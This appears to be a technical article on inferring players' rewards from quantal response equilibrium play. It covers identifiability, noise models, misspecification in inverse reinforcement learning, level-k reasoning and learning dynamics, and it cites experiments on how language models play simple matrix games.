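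According to Theorem 4.4, the solution is unique if and only if the matrix that multiplies θ has rank d and the players don't both choose uniformly at random. The second condition is redundant, because the norm constraint already rules out θ = 0, and with full rank any other θ makes at least one player favour some action. The proof in the appendix shows that uniform play would contradict the other assumptions.

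In the penalty-kick example, the weights at temperature λ = 0.5 were 1.05 for shooting left and 2.12 for the keeper diving the wrong way. If we instead fix the norm of the weights at 1, they become 0.44 and 0.90, and the temperature becomes 0.21.

The main experiment used random games with 10 actions per player, five weights, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations. The table gives the average error in θ over 50 trials. The last column shows the error that the wrong scale would cause even with unlimited data.

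| Temperature used | Error in θ | Error from scale alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the norm | 0.124 | 0 |
| 2 (the true value) | 0.140 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.045 | 1 |

All four rows scale the same least-squares estimate by different numbers, so they agree on the relative sizes of the weights. Nearly all the error in the last two rows comes from halving or doubling the whole vector. The blind method does slightly better than the one given the temperature. Using the exact norm removes the error in one of five dimensions, which is about enough to explain the difference.

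The errors in θ and λ fell at close to the expected 1/√N rate. So did the errors in the rewards of an eight-state Markov game, even when the method had to estimate the transition probabilities. Another test gave the method norms from a tenth to ten times the true one. The direction of θ stayed about equally accurate, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the norm.

Fixing the norm therefore replaces an assumption about the temperature with one about the stakes. If the stakes rose tenfold in a cup final and the players' temperature stayed the same, the method would give the same weights as before and a tenth of the temperature. The norm also depends on the units of the features. If the modeller records a wrong dive in the penalty kick as 2 instead of 1, its weight at λ = 0.5 falls from 2.12 to 1.06. Fixing the norm at 1 then gives a temperature of 0.34 instead of 0.21,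 although nothing about the players has changed.

In Markov games, the method fixes the norm of the Q-function's weights. That norm is even harder to know in advance, because the Q-function includes future rewards and entropy bonuses.

### The logarithm does the identifying

Entropy isn't the only bonus that makes players randomize. Let h be any convex function, and suppose the player maximizes

Σ_a μ(a) u(a) − λ Σ_a h(μ(a))

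By the same argument as for entropy, any two actions that the player uses must satisfy

u(a) − u(a′) = λ [h′(μ(a)) − h′(μ(a′))]

With h(μ) = μ log μ, the penalty is the negative entropy, and the right side is λ log(μ(a)/μ(a′)). A different h gives a different payoff difference for the same frequencies. The table compares three choices of h at λ = 0.5, scaled so that their payoff differences agree when both actions are almost equally likely.

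| Observed frequency of Stag | μ log μ (entropy) | μ² | −½ log μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.98 | 24.7 |

We can't tell from one equilibrium's data which column is right, since for each h some payoffs fit the frequencies exactly. The choice of h matters most for rare actions, which also have the least data. With h(μ) = μ², a player stops using the worse action once the payoff difference reaches 1, so the observer can then learn only that the difference is at least 1.

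Observing a player with a second partner doesn't show which h is right either. Hunter 1 played Stag 80.2% of the time with a partner who did so 90% of the time, and 5.7% of the time with a partner who did so 20% of the time. With entropy, this gave d1 = 1 and d2 = −2. With μ² it gives 0.82 and −1.31, and with −½ log μ it gives 1.68 and −5.57. Hunter 1 wants to match the partner in all three cases, but the strength of that preference and the relative sizes of d1 and d2 depend on h. A third partner would give three equations for two unknowns, which might show that a particular h is wrong.

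### Noise that can fit anything

The logit response can also come from adding independent extreme-value errors to the payoffs instead of an entropy bonus. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without this assumption about the errors, every joint policy in a finite one-shot game that gives every action positive probability is a QRE for some distribution of mean-zero errors. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they may be dependent but must all have the same distribution.

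*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) gives a construction in which errors that average zero lead a player to choose the worse action most of the time. Suppose Stag is better than Hare by 1 whatever the partner does, yet a hunter chooses Hare 90% of the time. This can happen if the hunter judges Stag's payoff correctly but misjudges Hare's by +2 with probability 0.9 and by −18 with probability 0.1. The errors in Hare's payoff average zero, but they make Hare look better than Stag 90% of the time.

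We can give both actions the same error distribution by drawing Stag's error uniformly between 0 and 20, then adding 2 to get Hare's and subtracting 20 if the sum exceeds 20. Hare's error is again 2 higher than Stag's 90% of the time and 18 lower otherwise.

Haile and colleagues point out that when the payoffs are unknown, the frequencies in a single game therefore contain no information about them. The feasible set is the whole space of rewards. Researchers who run laboratory experiments know the payoffs. If they also assume logit errors, λ is the only free parameter, and the model can fail to fit the data. In the inverse problem, even the logit model can fit any single equilibrium, because the inversion formula always gives rewards that match it.

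### Which restrictions are reasonable

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early draft of that paper by restricting the players' responses instead of the errors. In their regular QRE, every action has positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, and raising an action's payoff makes that action more likely. It also satisfies what they call monotonicity, meaning that an action with a higher expected payoff is always more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

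These conditions can rule out most patterns of play when the payoffs are known. In one of their games, Row gets 9 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. Column gets 1 if the actions differ and −1 if they match. Row's first action is better whenever Column plays its own first action more than 1/6 of the time. Column's first action is better whenever Row plays its first less than half the time. Monotonicity therefore requires Row to play its first action at least half the time and Column to play its first between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, which leaves a sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies.

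When the payoffs are unknown, monotonicity gives the observer inequalities instead of equations. In a one-shot game where a player uses 5 actions with different frequencies, the logit formula gives four equations for the average rewards, while monotonicity only gives their order. Still, order can be enough to identify the kind of game. For hunter 1 and the two partners, it gives

0.9·d1 + 0.1·d2 > 0

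0.2·d1 + 0.8·d2 < 0

Both inequalities can hold only if d1 is positive and d2 is negative. The observer can therefore conclude, without knowing the temperature or assuming logit noise, that hunter 1 wants to match the partner. The inequalities also put d2 between −9·d1 and −¼·d1, a range that contains all three estimates above.

Monotonicity can fail even when errors are independent and normal. Goeree and colleagues consider options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the error has a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The player chooses the worst option about 26% of the time (they say roughly half, which is too high) and the middle one almost never. An observer who used the logit formula would wrongly rank the worst option above the middle one.

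Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games, on the assumption that the error distribution doesn't change with the payoffs. Under this assumption, if hunter 1 plays Stag more often with the partner who plays Stag more often, then d1 is greater than d2, although the sign of each is still unknown. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) turns the same idea into a test that doesn't require logit errors. In experiments with games like the one between Row and Column, the test rejected QRE for the pooled data, but when players were tested individually, it rejected QRE for fewer than half of them.

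The assumption may be wrong, though. Haile and colleagues list experiments in which the best-fitting noise level changed with the size of the payoffs or as players gained experience. Suppose hunter 1's temperature was 0.5 with the first partner but 1 with the second. An observer who assumes 0.5 for both would infer d1 = 1 and d2 = −2, but the true values would be d1 = 1.2 and d2 = −3.8.

Goeree and colleagues also discuss a power law, where a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its payoff raised to the power 1/λ. They cite laboratory data from Laury and Holt (2002), where choices stayed about as variable when the payoffs grew, as a power law predicts. Under this law λ has no units, and an observer can infer the ratio of two payoffs from the choice frequencies, but not their difference. If a hunter plays Stag 90% of the time at λ = 0.5, Stag's expected payoff is three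 times Hare's. Even an observer who knows λ can't determine the scale of the payoffs.

Temperatures can also vary within a group. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer model players who respond to payoffs more or less strongly in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. Pooling such players' choices can distort the inferred relative sizes of payoff differences. Suppose half the players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 1. On average, they choose the better of two actions 87% of the time when it is better by 1, and 72% of the time when it is better by 0.2. An observer who fits a single temperature would conclude that the first difference is about twice the second, although it is five times as large.

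### How players value their future randomness

Over several periods, players' beliefs about their own future noise also matter. In an entropy-regularized game, a state with k equally good actions is worth λ log k more than a state with only one, because the player expects to collect the entropy bonus. Kang proves that in a single-agent problem, a player with no bonus behaves the same way if their payoffs have real random shocks that follow an extreme-value distribution. The player sees the shocks before choosing, so more actions give more chances of a good shock.

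If the noise consists of mistakes, there is no reason to look forward to it. In the agent QRE of *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, players expect their own future errors but don't value them. A state is then worth

W(s) = Σ_a μ(a | s) Q̄(s, a)

which is the soft value without the entropy bonus λH(μ).

*Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) studies a family of models that agree on one-shot choices but value future options differently. At temperature λ, these models subtract κλ log k from the soft value of having k options. Setting κ = 0 gives the entropy model. With κ = 1, a second equally good option adds no value, and one interpretation is that players need effortful attention to avoid choosing at random.

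The table compares the value of a final choice at λ = 0.5.

| Payoffs of the available actions | Entropy bonus | κ = 1 | Agent QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

These differences carry over to the inferred rewards. Under agent QRE, player 1's average reward for action a is

λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ(P^νV)(s, a) + γλ(P^νH)(s, a)

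where V is again free and H(s) is the entropy of player 1's own policy in state s. The last term is new. It credits an action for leading to states where the player will randomize a lot, because the player's reason for going there can't have been the entropy bonus.

For example, a hunter goes equally often to two valleys and stays in whichever one he chooses. He has one possible action each day in the first valley and two interchangeable actions in the second. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the entropy bonuses in the second valley total 3.12 after discounting. An observer who assumes the entropy model concludes that the rewards from going to the second valley must total 3.12 less, because otherwise the hunter would go there more often. An observer who assumes agent QRE concludes that the two valleys are equally good. Potential shaping can't reconcile these conclusions, because it changes the total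 for both valleys by the same amount.

The inferred rewards also depend on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose a hunter hunts stag on 75% of mornings, using three interchangeable trails equally often, and hare on the other 25%. If the modeller treats Stag as one action, it is inferred to be better than Hare by λ log 3, or 0.55 at λ = 0.5. If the modeller treats each trail as a separate action, all four actions are equally frequent, so they are inferred to be equally good.

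The modeller might also split the decision into two steps, choosing the animal first and then, without delay, the trail. Under the entropy model, the choice of trail adds a bonus of λ log 3 to Stag, so the observer again infers that Stag and Hare are equally good. Agent QRE adds no such bonus, and the observer infers a difference of 0.55. The answer under agent QRE therefore depends on whether the modeller describes the choice as one step or two. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* reports that this sensitivity matches some experiments by Schotter and colleagues (1994), in which people played games that differed only in such inessential details.

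Fudenberg and Strzalecki's work suggests a direct test in which players choose between having one option next period and having two equally good ones. With γ = 0.9, a player with an entropy bonus chooses to have two options 65% of the time at any temperature, because the bonus grows in proportion to λ. A player with κ = 1, or one who follows agent QRE, does so half the time. If a designer has trained artificial agents to maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, the observer already has a good reason to use the entropy model.

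### Learning rewards with the wrong model

Skalse and Abate have studied how much such mistakes matter with a single agent, comparing three models of its behavior. In the optimality model, the agent maximizes reward. In the maximal causal entropy model, it maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q*/λ), where Q* is the action's expected return if the agent acts optimally from the next period on. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most kinds of error, the entropy model fewer, and the optimality model none.

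The Boltzmann-rational model does well because it ranks actions by how often the agent takes them, so the inferred reward has the right optimal actions whenever the agent's most frequent actions are optimal. The entropy model does not guarantee this. If the hunter makes mistakes and slightly prefers the second valley, he will go there more often, but an observer who assumes an entropy bonus may still conclude that the first valley is better.

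Ranking every policy correctly is a stricter requirement than identifying the best one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann-rational model meets this requirement when only its temperature is wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that the entropy model also meets it despite any error in the weight on the entropy bonus. But for a wide class of models, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a badly wrong reward.

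The freedom to choose V causes this fragility. In the example of the agent who always walks from the camp to the valley, with a shortfall of 0.5 for each period of waiting, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91 and chooses a V of 0 at the camp and 100 in the valley. The inferred reward is −91 for walking and 9 for each period in the valley. With the assumed discount factor, the discounted valley rewards offset the −91, so walking is worth 0. With the true one, walking is worth −91 + 0.9·9/0.1 = −10 and waiting forever is worth −5, so an agent with this reward would never leave the camp. A tight bound on the rewards would limit this fragility by ruling out such a large V.

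An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can mislead the observer in a similar way. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person who goes to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, the quality of inference varied with the type of irrationality when the observer knew the type, but using the wrong model of behaviour made a much larger difference, and harmed inference.

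The tolerance for a wrong temperature partly carries over to games. Multiplying each player's rewards by a positive number preserves every Nash equilibrium, even if the observer makes a different error for each player. But it can change the QREs that a new team would reach. Suppose the hunters in the original Stag/Hare game have λ = 0.5. In the only QRE at that temperature, they almost always hunt hare. An observer who assumes λ = 1 infers payoff differences that are twice as large. A new team with the inferred rewards and λ = 0.5 behaves as the original hunters would at λ = 0.25, where there are three QREs, including one where both hunt stag 97.6% of the time.

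The Boltzmann-rational model's other advantage holds only against the opponents in the data. If hunter 1's most frequent action is the best reply to the observed partner, it will also be the best reply under the inferred rewards. But if the partner behaves differently, the best reply under those rewards may be wrong.

The sensitivity to transition probabilities is more serious in games with several states. In player 1's induced decision problem, the transition law P^ν depends on the other players' policies, so a mistake about how they play is also a mistake about the transitions.

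## What the model assumes about how the players reason

An observer with the right temperature and noise distribution can still misread players who aren't in a QRE. Freihaut and Ramponi describe the QRE as reflecting bounded rationality, but it still requires players to know how often the others take each action, including by mistake, and to respond to those exact frequencies. The inversion formula also requires all the records to come from the same QRE.

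### Players who mix on purpose

Suppose hunting stag alone is dangerous, which lowers its payoff in the original Stag/Hare game from 0 to −2. Then d1 = 1 and d2 = −4, and in the mixed Nash equilibrium both hunters play Stag 80% of the time. Each hunter is then indifferent between Stag and Hare, but the inversion formula gives Stag a higher average payoff, by λ log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39λ, or 0.69 at λ = 0.5. The formula derives a hunter's preferences from how often they play each action, but in a mixed Nash equilibrium those frequencies serve only to keep the partner indifferent.

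An observer can tell a mixed Nash equilibrium from a QRE by changing one player's payoffs and leaving the other's alone. In the Nash equilibrium, only the other player's probabilities change, whereas in a QRE the player whose payoffs changed adjusts too.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran this test on six language models. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants to mismatch. Every prize is one or two units, except that Row gets k units at Top and Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. When Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play the game with k = 8, 96% of Row players chose Top. When allowed to reason before answering, Foster's models chose Top 95% to 99.7% of the time.

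Neither the people nor the models played the Nash mixture. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts the direction of their deviation from it but has trouble matching the size. If both players have the same temperature, Row chooses Top at most about 85% of the time at k = 8, whatever that temperature is, because Column reacts by choosing Left less often. Row could exceed that limit only by having a lower temperature than Column or by overestimating how often Column chooses Left.

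Some models mixed once Foster gave them a random-number tool. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 used it in nearly every decision, and its choices as Row then barely changed with k. A Column player who mixes like this at k = 8 plays Left one time in eight, and the inversion formula would give Right an advantage of 1.95λ when it has none. Google's Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of decisions at k = 4 and k = 8, and kept favouring Top.

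### Several equilibria in one set of records

When records pool two equilibria, such as the two QREs of the Stag/Hare game, players can look indifferent when they aren't. The joint frequencies reveal this because the players' actions are correlated, and it doesn't take many records to notice. If half the pairs of hunters always hunt stag and half always hunt hare, the two hunters in every pair make the same choice. If every hunter tossed a coin instead, the chance of ten pairs all matching would be 1 in 1,024.

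*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) allows for correlated actions by changing the equilibrium concept. Each player receives a recommended action, as in a correlated equilibrium, but may now follow it even when another action would be better by a limited amount. The model selects the joint distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies these limits. With the limits fitted to the data, it matched how people played twelve two-by-two games more closely than the logit QRE did, and it also fit games between OpenAI models better overall.

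That is weaker evidence of correlated play than it looks, because the joint frequencies in a two-by-two game contain only three free numbers and this model has four adjustable limits, while a logit QRE has at most two temperatures. The logit QRE fitted better on human–AI data that Zhao and colleagues constructed by treating the two sides as independent.

An observer who sees only one player's choices can't use joint frequencies. Foster found that at k = 2, Gemma 4, playing Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half the prompts, so Gemma 4 chose Top 50% of the time, as a player flipping a fair coin would. The observer can tell that the choices weren't random only by splitting the replies by listing order.

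### Wrong beliefs about the other player

Level-k models drop the assumption that players know how others behave. A level-0 player chooses uniformly at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive hierarchy, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. Quantal level-k models add logit noise to the responses.

Consider a level-1 hunter with logit noise in the original Stag/Hare game, with λ = 0.5. This hunter expects any partner to play Stag half the time, so Stag looks worse by 0.5, and the hunter plays it 27% of the time with everyone. An observer records this with one partner who plays Stag 90% of the time and another who does so 20% of the time, and assumes that the hunter knows these frequencies:

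0.9·d1 + 0.1·d2 = −0.5

0.2·d1 + 0.8·d2 = −0.5

The solution is d1 = d2 = −0.5, so the observer concludes that Hare is dominant, although the hunter wants to match the partner's action. Adding a second opponent should have identified the rewards, but it made the observer confident in the wrong ones. One way to test the conclusion is to tell the hunter how often each partner hunts stag. If Hare were better by 0.5 whatever the partner did, this information would not change the hunter's behavior.

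Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) provide evidence on how common such players are in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*. They pooled ten datasets of people playing two-player games, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, and repeated this for ten random ways of dividing the games. When a game had several QREs, they used the one on the path from uniform play, so they were also testing that selection rule.

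QRE predicted better than the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models on some of the individual datasets and worse on others, including the pooled data. Quantal level-k did best overall. The pooled test data were about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely under quantal level-k as under uniform random choice, compared with about 10⁹⁰ times for the cognitive hierarchy model. Noise and limited reasoning both seem to matter, but QRE models only noise.

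In the quantal level-k estimates, level-1 players had a temperature of about 6 cents, but level-2 players acted as if level-1 players' temperature were 20 cents. Taken literally, this means level-2 players thought level-1 players were about three times as noisy as they were. Wright and Leyton-Brown offer another interpretation, in which level-2 players also expect to meet some level-0 players, and the high temperature stands in for that mixture. Their beliefs could then be fairly sensible, since the model puts about a third of people at level 0.

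*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) supports the same conclusion with a much larger experiment, covering 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-by-two games. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and a neural network trained on the same data scores 100%, Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A level-1 model with logit noise and risk aversion scored 82%, and a level-2 model scored 96% when both the noise and the players' beliefs about others' noise could differ from game to game.

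In both studies, people played without getting to know their opponents. Two hunters who have met often have had the chance to correct their beliefs, so the evidence against QRE is strongest for first encounters.

Language models can also resemble level-1 players. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, gave four open models from 2024 and 2025 all 144 two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. A quantal level-k fit placed three of the models, and people who had played the same games, near level 1. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, scored 2.07. A simple classifier could identify from the models' internal activations which action the player's own payoffs favoured, but did no better than chance for the opponent's. This fits level 1, where the opponent's payoffs play no part,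 but is harder to reconcile with GPT-OSS's score.

We can't tell from a model's choices alone how it reached them. In Foster's game, Top is the best response to a random opponent whenever k is above 2, so models that choose Top look like level-1 players. But in all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster sampled and read, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and still argued for a single action.

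Fitting a temperature to a language model's choices does not show that the model is in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls its fitted value a reduced-form statistic. This value measures how sharply choices respond to a fixed payoff formula combined with a simple rule for updating beliefs about the opponent. In a bluffing game, the formula includes a bonus that is not part of the game's actual payoffs.

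### Players who are still learning

Players who are still learning aren't in equilibrium. Suppose a hunter with the original payoffs initially estimates that Stag brings no gain over Hare, and the hunter's partner always hunts hare. Each evening the hunter moves the estimated gain from Stag a tenth of the way towards the gain it would have brought that day, which is −2. At λ = 0.5, the hunter plays Stag 50% of the time on the first morning, 40% on the second and 8% on the tenth. The average over the ten mornings is 23%, and an observer who treats this as settled play infers a gain of −0.62 instead of −2.

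But learning also leaves evidence that settled play doesn't. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, infer payoffs from the way players' choices change over time. In their model, a player keeps a score for each action and updates it after every round:

new score = (1 − α)·old score + α·(payoff the action would have had against what the others just did)

The player then chooses by the logit formula, using the scores as payoffs. The method searches for the payoff rule that makes the observed sequence of choices most likely.

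For the hunters, this lets us tell d1 and d2 apart even with a single partner. When the partner hunts stag, the score difference between Stag and Hare moves towards d1, and when the partner hunts hare, it moves towards d2. The log-odds of playing Stag the next day therefore differ by α(d1 − d2)/λ between the two cases. With α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and the original payoffs, the difference is 0.6, so an undecided hunter would play Stag 55% of the time after the partner hunts stag and 40% after the partner hunts hare. This reaction gives a second equation for d1 and d2, in addition to the one from the hunter's average behaviour.

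An and Du prove that when a player responds to a known action, payoff differences are identified separately for each opponent action. Their proof covers a player who reacts only to the previous round, with α = 1. It doesn't directly cover players with a longer memory, but the hunter example shows why the idea can still work for them.

The method requires the observer to know how the players learn. In simulations with four players and five actions each, it recovered payoff differences better than its competitors when given the right learning rule. With the wrong learning parameters, such as a wrong temperature, its errors grew as the fitting went on. The players also have to see, or work out, what their other actions would have earned, and the partner still has to play stag at some times and hare at others.

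To check whether play has settled, an observer can compare early records with late ones and see whether choices depend on earlier rounds. Liao and colleagues' method, for example, assumes that choices are independent draws from one QRE. But dependence doesn't always mean that players are learning. Foster asked six language models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, whereas independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences had exactly five of each letter, so the frequencies alone would have looked like perfect randomization.

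### Actions the players can't take or don't consider

Suppose the hunters would love to hunt boar, but the law forbids it. Boar never appears in the records, so the inversion formula makes its payoff infinitely low. A common way to avoid infinities is to add half an observation to each count. If a hunter always plays Stag and λ = 0.5, the inferred payoff for boar is then 3.8 below that for stag after 1,000 mornings, and 7.3 below after a million. The gap depends on how long the observer watched, not on how much the hunters like boar. Under the inferred rewards, the hunters would go on ignoring boar even if the law changed.

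An observer who knows about the ban on hunting boar can leave boar out of the model. The logit formula still gives the same payoff differences among the permitted actions, and the payoff of boar can take any value. But a hunter who has never thought of hunting boar produces the same records, and in that case the observer has no law to look up. The best test is to mention boar to the hunter and see whether the hunter's choices change.

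Missing actions can also reflect how an agent carries out its instructions. Another of Foster's tasks had no opponent, and neither choice earned a reward. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, say 3/4, and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and Gemma 4 reasoned without the random-number tool, it chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. The inversion formula would give an infinite preference for that letter. With the tool, all six models came close to the stated probabilities, but for 3/4 the formula would still give a preference of λ log 3.

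### Why use QRE at all?

One reason is that Nash equilibrium predicts people's actions less well than QRE. In 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, people took actions that every Nash equilibrium gives probability zero, so the data would be impossible under exact Nash play. Adding a chance of random choice fixes that, but the model still predicted worse than QRE on all but two of the datasets, and its best fit put well over half the weight on random choice. QRE at least captures the fact that people make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more.

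QRE is also easy to invert, because the equations are linear in the unknown payoffs once the observer substitutes the opponent's observed frequencies. A level-1 player's equations are linear too, because the player's belief about the opponent is uniform. A level-2 player's belief depends on the opponent's payoffs, which are also unknown, so the observer has to solve nonlinear equations for both players at once. If the players are at different levels, the observer must also estimate how many are at each.

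The case for QRE is strongest for artificial agents. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* notes that multi-agent reinforcement learning often uses entropy bonuses to stabilize training and encourage exploration. If designers train every agent with a fixed bonus until none can improve, and the agents then sample actions from their learned policies, they are in a QRE by construction. Many training runs won't meet these conditions. Engineers may shrink the bonus during training, stop before the policies settle, or have the finished agent always take its most probable action, which removes the action frequencies that the inversion needs.

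Language models also turn scores into probabilities with an exponential formula and a temperature, but their scores are for the next piece of text and need not track payoffs. When Foster had the Nemotron 3.5 model answer without reasoning, it chose the same action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.
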